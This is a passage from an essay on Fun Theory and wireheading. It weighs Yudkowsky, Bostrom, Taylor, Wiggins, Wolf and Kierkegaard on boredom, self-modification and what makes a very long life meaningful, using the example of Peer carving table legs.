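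Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found clearer evidence that how much people use something is a poor measure of how much it benefits them. American students wanted about $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks if everyone else kept using it. But they would have paid about $28 to have everyone at their college, themselves included, give it up. Many used it mainly because others did, and would have preferred a world without it.

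### Temptation over a very long life

*31 Laws of Fun* describes a worse danger, which is living permanently within reach of a perfectly realistic virtual world or an overwhelmingly pleasant drug. A person would have to resist at every moment, and even a tiny daily risk of giving in becomes large over a very long life. Suppose a woman has a one-in-a-million chance of giving in on any day, and nobody who gives in ever comes back. Her chance of holding out is 97 per cent over eighty years, 69 per cent over a thousand, and less than 3 per cent over ten thousand.

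Addiction to real drugs is less permanent than addiction to the virtual world. Robinson and Berridge report that 25 to 40 per cent of people who try heroin become addicted, and that many people who abuse drugs in their teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties. If people could recover from the virtual world, the figures would be much better.

Yudkowsky suggests that the more dangerous an option is, the harder it should be to unlock. He hopes that by the time people can build a gun, they will understand what happens when they fire it. A lock that took a month of hard work to open would stop the woman from going in because of one bad evening. It would not stop her if she still wanted to go in after that month, but by then she might be entitled to decide for herself.

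### One excellent game after another

The comparison with wireheading is strongest for entertainment that people keep using without enjoying, such as slot machines for many gamblers and perhaps some social media feeds, because even a hedonist should want these people to stop. It also applies to games and shows that replace the achievements or friends a person wants. It is weak for chess, most novels or an evening of jokes.

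Yudkowsky also complains that playing one really great video game after another "does not make a life story". One of his laws is that life should not consist of disconnected episodes with no long-term consequences. A reader objected that he seemed to assume nothing could carry over from one virtual experience to the next, although players can discuss them, learn from them, and compete or cooperate in them.

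The objection is right about many games, but it doesn't refute the rule. Two women might each play fifty excellent games in fifty years. One plays alone and has half forgotten each game by the time she starts another. The other plays with her brother and two school friends. They still argue about a siege they lost in the ninth game, and they haven't fully trusted one another's plans since. Her games are no better than the first woman's, but they are connected, so Yudkowsky's rule gives no reason to criticise her life.

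It is less clear that a good life has to be a story. The philosopher Galen Strawson argued in 2004 that some people, himself included, live perfectly well without experiencing their lives as stories. Yudkowsky could accept this and keep the part of his rule about lasting consequences, which does not require people to see their lives that way. He would have to add that the consequences should be worth having, since some lasting consequences, such as a gambler's debts, are bad.

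Connections of this kind would be harder to keep in a life of thousands of years. After nine hundred games, the siege in the ninth might no longer mean anything to the players, however much they had enjoyed arguing about it. They would need something that outlasted their memories of particular games, such as a skill that kept developing or a lasting friendship.

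## Being absorbed in something that is not worth doing

A player who no longer cared about the siege in the ninth game could look for a better game, or she could change herself so that the next siege thrilled her as much as the first. Bostrom expects advanced technology to make human nature malleable enough for this. Such a change would remove the feeling of boredom, but something might still be wrong. Bostrom studies such remote possibilities because, in words Hammerton quotes, they can serve as "a kind of philosophical particle accelerator" for finding out what our values are made of.

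A person who switched off her boredom would lose the signal that she could put her attention to better use. If she spent her time carving table legs, a program could give her the same information by sending her a message after every thousandth leg. The harder case is one where she reads the message, has nothing urgent to do, and happily goes back to carving.

### Sisyphus and the temple

In Greek myth, the gods condemned Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill for ever, and the stone rolled back down each time he reached the top. In *The Meaning of Life*, the American philosopher Richard Taylor (1967) argued that this existence is meaningless because nothing comes of the work. It would be just as pointless even if the work were easy, with a pebble in place of the stone, or if Sisyphus rolled a different stone each time. But if the stones stayed at the top and he built them into a beautiful and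 lasting temple, his work would have a point.

Taylor then lets the stones roll down again and changes Sisyphus instead. The gods put a substance in his veins that makes him want only to roll stones, and they promise that he can do so forever. His work still achieves nothing, but he now feels as if he were in heaven. At first Taylor says that Sisyphus's life has gained no meaning except in his own eyes. Later Taylor decides that this inner meaning was "perhaps just what we were seeking".

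Taylor changes his mind when he reconsiders the temple. Suppose Sisyphus hates rolling stones but longs to finish the building. After ages of toil he succeeds, and then he has nothing to do but admire it for eternity, which Taylor calls "infinite boredom". He also thinks that most human work resembles the labour of Sisyphus. Parents raise children who will raise children, and a farmhouse that somebody worked to build ends up ruined and full of weeds. The family who lived there didn't need it to last, because they cared about what they were doing each day. Taylor concludes that the meaning of a life comes from within, from the will to do what one is doing.

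Taylor is right about the finished temple, for the same reason that Yudkowsky wants goals that are good to pursue as well as to reach. But Taylor compares only endless work without a result and a result without any further work. Sisyphus could finish the temple and start on a bridge, and he might enjoy the building while also wanting the bridge. A result can also be worthwhile without lasting forever. A nurse who relieves a man's pain for one night has done some good, even if he dies the next day. The farmhouse also did some good because it kept a family warm, while rolling the stone helped nobody.

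The changed Sisyphus may not even be happy. As Taylor describes him, each stone relieves his craving only for a moment, which sounds more like the "wanting" of the cocaine users than like pleasure. The argument is strongest if we imagine that he loves the work.

Taylor himself later abandoned this conclusion and held, in *The Meaning of Life (III)*, that lives are meaningful only if they are creative. By that standard, Peer's operas give his life more meaning than his table legs do, however much he enjoys both. That standard seems too narrow, though. A man who nurses his dying wife creates nothing, but it would be strange to call what he does meaningless.

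### Looking for reasons

In "Truth, Invention, and the Meaning of Life", a lecture published by the British Academy (1976), the philosopher David Wiggins argued that Taylor's first view misdescribes how life looks from within. People deciding what to do question their wants and look for something good in the things they might pursue, rather than just finding out what they want most and doing it. Often they couldn't go on if they thought there was nothing good in what they were pursuing. If Sisyphus asked what was good about having a stone at the top of a hill, he could answer only that he wanted it there. If he came to believe Taylor's theory, he might lose the enthusiasm that the theory relies on.

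Wiggins also objects that the theory can't explain why some lives make more sense than others. He describes a pig-breeder who buys more land to grow more corn to feed more hogs to buy more land, and so on. It is much easier to say what is good about digging a ditch with a man one likes than to say what is good about the pig-breeder's life. If meaning came only from the will, the only relevant difference between the two would be how keen each person was.

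Wiggins thought nothing could have value if nobody cared about anything. He compared value to colour. A pillar box looks red to us because it is red, but it counts as red only because there are creatures who see as we do. In the same way, people can want something because it is good, although goodness depends on what creatures like us care about. This explains how Peer could be wrong about table legs as long as most people feel otherwise. The view's implications are less clear if everyone has an exoself and loves table legs.

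### Loving what deserves it

In *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters*, Susan Wolf (2007) combines what Taylor and his critics each get right. She argues that meaning arises when "subjective attraction meets objective attractiveness" and the person can act on that attraction. Someone who smokes cannabis all day, or lives to copy out *War and Peace* by hand, may love what he does, but it doesn't deserve so much love. An assembly-line worker may do something useful but take no pride in it. Neither kind of life is meaningful in her sense.

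For an activity to make life meaningful, the person doing it also has to care about what makes it worthwhile. Wolf imagines that Sisyphus's stone, without his knowing it, scares away vultures that would otherwise spread terror and disease in a nearby community. She can't see how this valuable result makes his life more meaningful if he doesn't care about it. Likewise, Peer's life would not become more meaningful if somebody secretly used his table legs to make tables for a school.

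Wolf doubts that the gods did Sisyphus a favour. She can think of only two ways he might find stone-rolling fulfilling. Either the substance deludes him into seeing something in it that isn't there, or it has dulled his mind so that he can't notice that the work is futile or imagine anything better. Either way, he has lost something. She thinks delusion is more likely, because finding an activity fulfilling involves judging it to be good, whereas enjoying a ripe peach does not. She says people may disagree about whether he is better off overall, but even those who prefer a happy Sisyphus to an unhappy one can agree that it would be better not to be Sisyphus at all.

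Sisyphus might also love rolling stones without thinking it important, as some people love whistling, in which case he would be neither deluded nor dull. Wolf could reply that this is pleasure and not fulfilment, and that a life full of pleasures can still lack something. That seems right, but it is a milder criticism, because Sisyphus would be missing one good thing, perhaps a very great one, without having made any mistake.

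On Taylor's 1967 view, Peer's life is as meaningful as anyone's. Wolf would have us judge each of his vocations separately. His work on the brain and on group theory was worthwhile even though nobody will read his theorems, since she allows that a scorned artist or a lonely inventor can have a meaningful life. But she would probably call him deluded about carving table legs, because *Complex Novelty* describes him as having modified himself to find it worthwhile as well as pleasant. He can hardly be stupid, since he had just proved new results in mathematics.

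One of Yudkowsky's readers defended carving table legs as a pursuit of perfection. A carver who had made one perfect leg could still try to show that he made perfect legs every time, which no number of successes would completely prove. Another reader knew a mathematics professor who had made many archery bows and still enjoyed making them. These are better defences than saying that Peer is happy, because they point to something good in the craft.

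But the carver looking for proof soon learns very little from each new leg. Suppose he starts with no idea how reliable he is and uses Laplace's rule, a standard way of estimating a chance from past results. After *n* perfect legs in a row, he should put the chance of spoiling the next one at 1/(*n* + 2). His second perfect leg lowers this chance from a third to a quarter, but his 162,330th lowers it by only about one in 26 billion.

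Wolf admits that she has no theory of which things are worthy of love, and her examples are debatable. She counts basketball as worthwhile but not crosswords or sudoku, though a good crossword takes wit to set and to solve. She is more convincing when she says that love can be out of proportion to what its object merits. A goldfish deserves some care and a crossword half an hour, but neither seems enough for a whole life. This leaves room for carving as a hobby, and one of Yudkowsky's readers could not picture a utopia without whittling.

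She also points out that many of the doubtful activities are useless, and many are so mechanical that they would bore a person of ordinary intelligence. In the world Fun Theory describes, hardly anything has a practical use, so we would have to judge activities mainly by whether they would bore such a person. Boredom would then be evidence about what is worth doing, and somebody who had switched it off would have lost one of her ways of finding out.

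### Boredom and boringness

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom draws a related distinction between boredom, a feeling that technology could remove, and interestingness, a feature of a life or a world that depends on what happens in it. Peer, whom Bostrom also discusses, is never bored, but his life is boring. A drug or a brain edit could increase his interest in his life, but making the life itself more interesting would require changing what it contains.

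Bostrom thinks people may value interestingness because seeking new information and varied challenges helped our ancestors learn. Yudkowsky gives a similar explanation of why people value novelty. An evolutionary origin would not make the value of interestingness an illusion, just as the evolution of parental love does not make children unlovable.

How interesting something is depends partly on how many people's experience we compare it with. A woman's first love affair is new to her, but billions of people have had one before. If only things new to a whole civilisation counted, hardly anybody's life would be interesting even today. If eight billion people made a million such discoveries a year, each person would average one about every 8,000 years. If the population grew to a trillion and the number of discoveries stayed the same, each person would average one every million years. Bostrom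 thinks that interestingness in this objective sense will probably peak around the time people develop superintelligent machines.

Within a single life, the most interesting years come first if interest is measured by how much each new experience adds to what a person already knows. Learning fifty words doubles the vocabulary of a toddler who knows fifty, but adds only a sixth of one per cent to that of an adult who knows 30,000. *Book Review* quotes Bostrom telling his students that his lectures will probably interest them less than the toy xylophone they got when they turned one. He hopes that their more sophisticated minds make up for this. If there were no new ideas left to have, though, he would expect the extra years of a long life to become less and less interesting fairly soon.

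No single scale is right, because people hope for different things. A mathematician who wants to be the first to prove a theorem will be disappointed if somebody proved it last year, but a father watching his daughter's first steps doesn't mind that other children have walked. Most of what people enjoy doesn't depend on being first, so most people would lose little if their civilisation ran out of discoveries, though a few would lose a great deal.

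Bostrom also doubts that a life that had stopped developing would be monotonous. He compares it to a "living kaleidoscope" that keeps producing new patterns from fixed rules. This is only partly reassuring, because someone who understands how a kaleidoscope works may learn little from its next pattern.

Bostrom's better answer is that interest isn't the only thing worth having. A reader might get all the insight she could from Shakespeare in a few decades, but a cup of tea on her 200th birthday could be as good as one she drank a century earlier. Bostrom numbers that cup 162,330, one more than the number of Peer's table legs. *Book Review* adds the example of a British aristocrat who reads the paper, walks his dog, plays snooker and ends the day with Jane Austen. His life isn't fascinating, but nobody accuses him of wireheading. A boring life can therefore be fairly good, so people can't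 be troubled by Peer's life only because it is boring.

Bostrom suggests that people who had run out of art could slightly change their standards of interest, so that they noticed ever finer differences. Whether this would be cheating depends on which differences they came to notice. A listener who learns to hear how two violinists phrase the same melody is noticing something that affects what the music expresses. Someone who edits her brain to be enthralled by the number of hairs on each bow has only lowered her standards.

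### Rotating the crops

People were trying to cure boredom by changing themselves long before anyone imagined editing a brain. The Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard described one method in *Either/Or* (1843), which he wrote under invented names. The first half is presented as the papers of a young man called A, who lives for beauty and enjoyment. In an essay called "Rotation of Crops", A says that boredom is the root of all evil. He claims that the gods created human beings because they were bored, and created Eve because Adam was bored alone.

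According to A, most people fight boredom by changing their surroundings. They tire of the countryside and move to town, or tire of their homeland and go abroad. They eat off porcelain, then silver, then gold. He thinks this is hopeless because there is always another change to want. Like a sensible farmer who keeps the same field but varies the crop and the way he grows it, A limits his surroundings and varies himself. He points out that a prisoner in solitary confinement can find a spider very entertaining. When an acquaintance bored him with philosophical lectures, A noticed the sweat gather on the man's forehead, run down his nose and hang there in a drop. After that he encouraged the lectures so that he could watch the sweat.

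This skill is impressive, and it would suit a long life in a small world because it needs no extra resources. Unlike the changed Sisyphus, A is neither deluded nor dull, since the drop of sweat really is there and he noticed it by being observant.

To keep his freedom, though, A has to be able to drop anything as soon as it threatens to bore him. For this reason he warns against friendship, marriage and official posts, and he practises forgetting as well as remembering. In the second half of the book, an older judge tells him that by living this way he commits to nothing, and that he has one mood after another but no lasting self that chooses among them. The judge defends marriage, in which two people have to renew the same love every day.

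A's commitment to avoiding boredom makes the charge fair, because he treats everyone he meets as material for his entertainment. He watches the lecturer's nose and doesn't care what the man is trying to tell him. Wolf, by contrast, describes spending a depressing hour in a cramped hospital room with her brother, who is irritable and in pain. She goes because she loves him, not because she expects to enjoy it or feels obliged to go. Caring about anybody for long requires putting up with some boredom, and A has arranged his life to avoid it.

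The judge's argument is less conclusive for lives of thousands of years. Few people could be sure of keeping a promise to love the same person for ten thousand years. But someone can be committed without promising forever, by staying with a friend, a language or an orchestra through the dull periods and leaving only for a better reason than boredom.

### Changing the world before the mind

Yudkowsky's rule is to change environments before minds, the opposite of A's advice. A woman who is bored with her job can look for a better one and compare the two. If she edits herself to love the job she has, she may never find out what was wrong with it. The rule also protects her from other people, because an employer who could make his workers enjoy anything would have no reason to improve the work.

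Removing boredom could also do accidental harm. In "Growing Up Is Hard" (2009), another post in the series, Yudkowsky warns that the parts of the brain evolved to work together, so changing one may upset the rest. Someone who removed her boredom might also lose her curiosity, or stop noticing when she was boring her friends.

Still, some changes to one's own mind are reasonable. A smoker may want to lose his craving for cigarettes. A man who finds hospital visits tedious might turn down his boredom for an hour to listen properly to his sister. A company lawyer who commented on *Complex Novelty* handled many similar contracts and thought people could learn to enjoy mechanical work, but wanted to combine this with the ability to think critically when needed. These edits all serve something the person already cares about. It would be wise to make them reversible and to ask a friend to watch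 for bad effects, since the person who has changed may be the last to notice.

By this standard, the verdict on Peer depends on what he wanted before he had an exoself. If he wanted to understand the world, he betrayed that aim by giving himself a love of carving. But if all he ever wanted was to be contentedly busy, the exoself has served him well. One reader was most disturbed that Peer had altered himself to want to carve table legs. The alteration can't be the whole objection, because few people would be disturbed if he had altered himself to want to help his neighbours.

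### Readers who would accept the bliss

Yudkowsky refuses to become a contented blob because he doesn't want to be one. That is reason enough for him, since nobody has to prove that a way of life is worthless before declining it. But it gives no reason to refuse to anyone who does want to be a blob, as some of his readers did.

One reader could not see why they shouldn't become "orgasmium", matter that does nothing except feel pleasure. The reader admitted that it would be disgusting to watch this happen to somebody else, but thought that was only because it looked so much like a terrible injury. The reader also thought drug addiction was bad because it damaged people's health, and here a benevolent god would prevent any damage. When somebody suggested that the orgasmium might eventually hate its condition, as addicts sometimes do, the reader could not imagine anyone choosing to give up so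 much happiness.

The prediction that we wouldn't mind after the change is probably correct, but it doesn't justify the change. People whose brains had turned to jelly wouldn't complain either, and their silence wouldn't justify what had happened to them. Another reader pointed out that if "I wouldn't care any more" were a good argument for wireheading, it would be an equally good argument for shooting oneself. The same reader proposed treating one's future self as another person. Few of us would turn a friend into a blob just because he would soon stop objecting.

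Unlike a dead person, however, the blob would be enjoying itself, and the person who became one would have agreed to it. So the comparison undermines one argument for becoming a blob without showing that it would be as bad as dying. If somebody understands what they are giving up, wants nothing else and is not abandoning anyone who depends on them, it is hard to find an argument against this choice that they would have to accept. If Wolf objected that their life would have no meaning, for example, they could reply that they don't want a meaningful life.

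Other people could still reasonably ask them to wait. The choice can't be undone once the wish to undo it has gone, and most people have been grateful that they didn't get something they wanted. Waiting ten years would take only a thousandth of a life that could otherwise last ten thousand.

### Interests that nobody chose

Another commenter told Yudkowsky that his horror at Peer only reflected the preferences he happened to have. If Peer has wired himself to get the greatest possible satisfaction from carving, the commenter argued, no alternative would be more meaningful. The commenter's one reservation was that carving did nothing to protect Peer's life, so it would be more sensible to wire oneself to enjoy preserving one's life. Someone else wondered what the point of fun was if the desire for it was just another product of evolution, like hunger, and people could have that desire removed.

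People don't choose most of their interests. Evolution made them curious, and a cellist may owe her career to a neighbour who happened to own a cello. Peer has had more choice than she has, because he accepted the exoself. So Yudkowsky can't defend ordinary interests by saying that we chose them freely. But he doesn't need to, because where an interest came from doesn't settle whether it is a good one. A boy who learned arithmetic from a cruel teacher is still right that seven and five make twelve. By the same principle, if Peer's love of carving is worse than the cellist's love of music, the reason can't be that a machine gave it to him.

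A better reason is that her love of music can change with what she learns. She may find one composer shallow after playing him for years, or discover that she has misunderstood another. She might give up an orchestra because her daughter needs her. Peer's interests change when a timer runs out, regardless of what he has learned about table legs. If the exoself gave him a love of astronomy that he could test, develop and outgrow for reasons of his own, its random origin would matter much less, since plenty of people have found their life's work through a chance remark.

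John Stuart Mill proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. Peer has tried mathematics, opera, brain science and carving, each for long enough to know it thoroughly, but his preferences among them are worthless as evidence because the exoself decides them. Anyone who edits her own interests will have the same problem, since she is likely to approve afterwards of whatever she has become. She should therefore get advice before the edit, including from people who have refused the same one.
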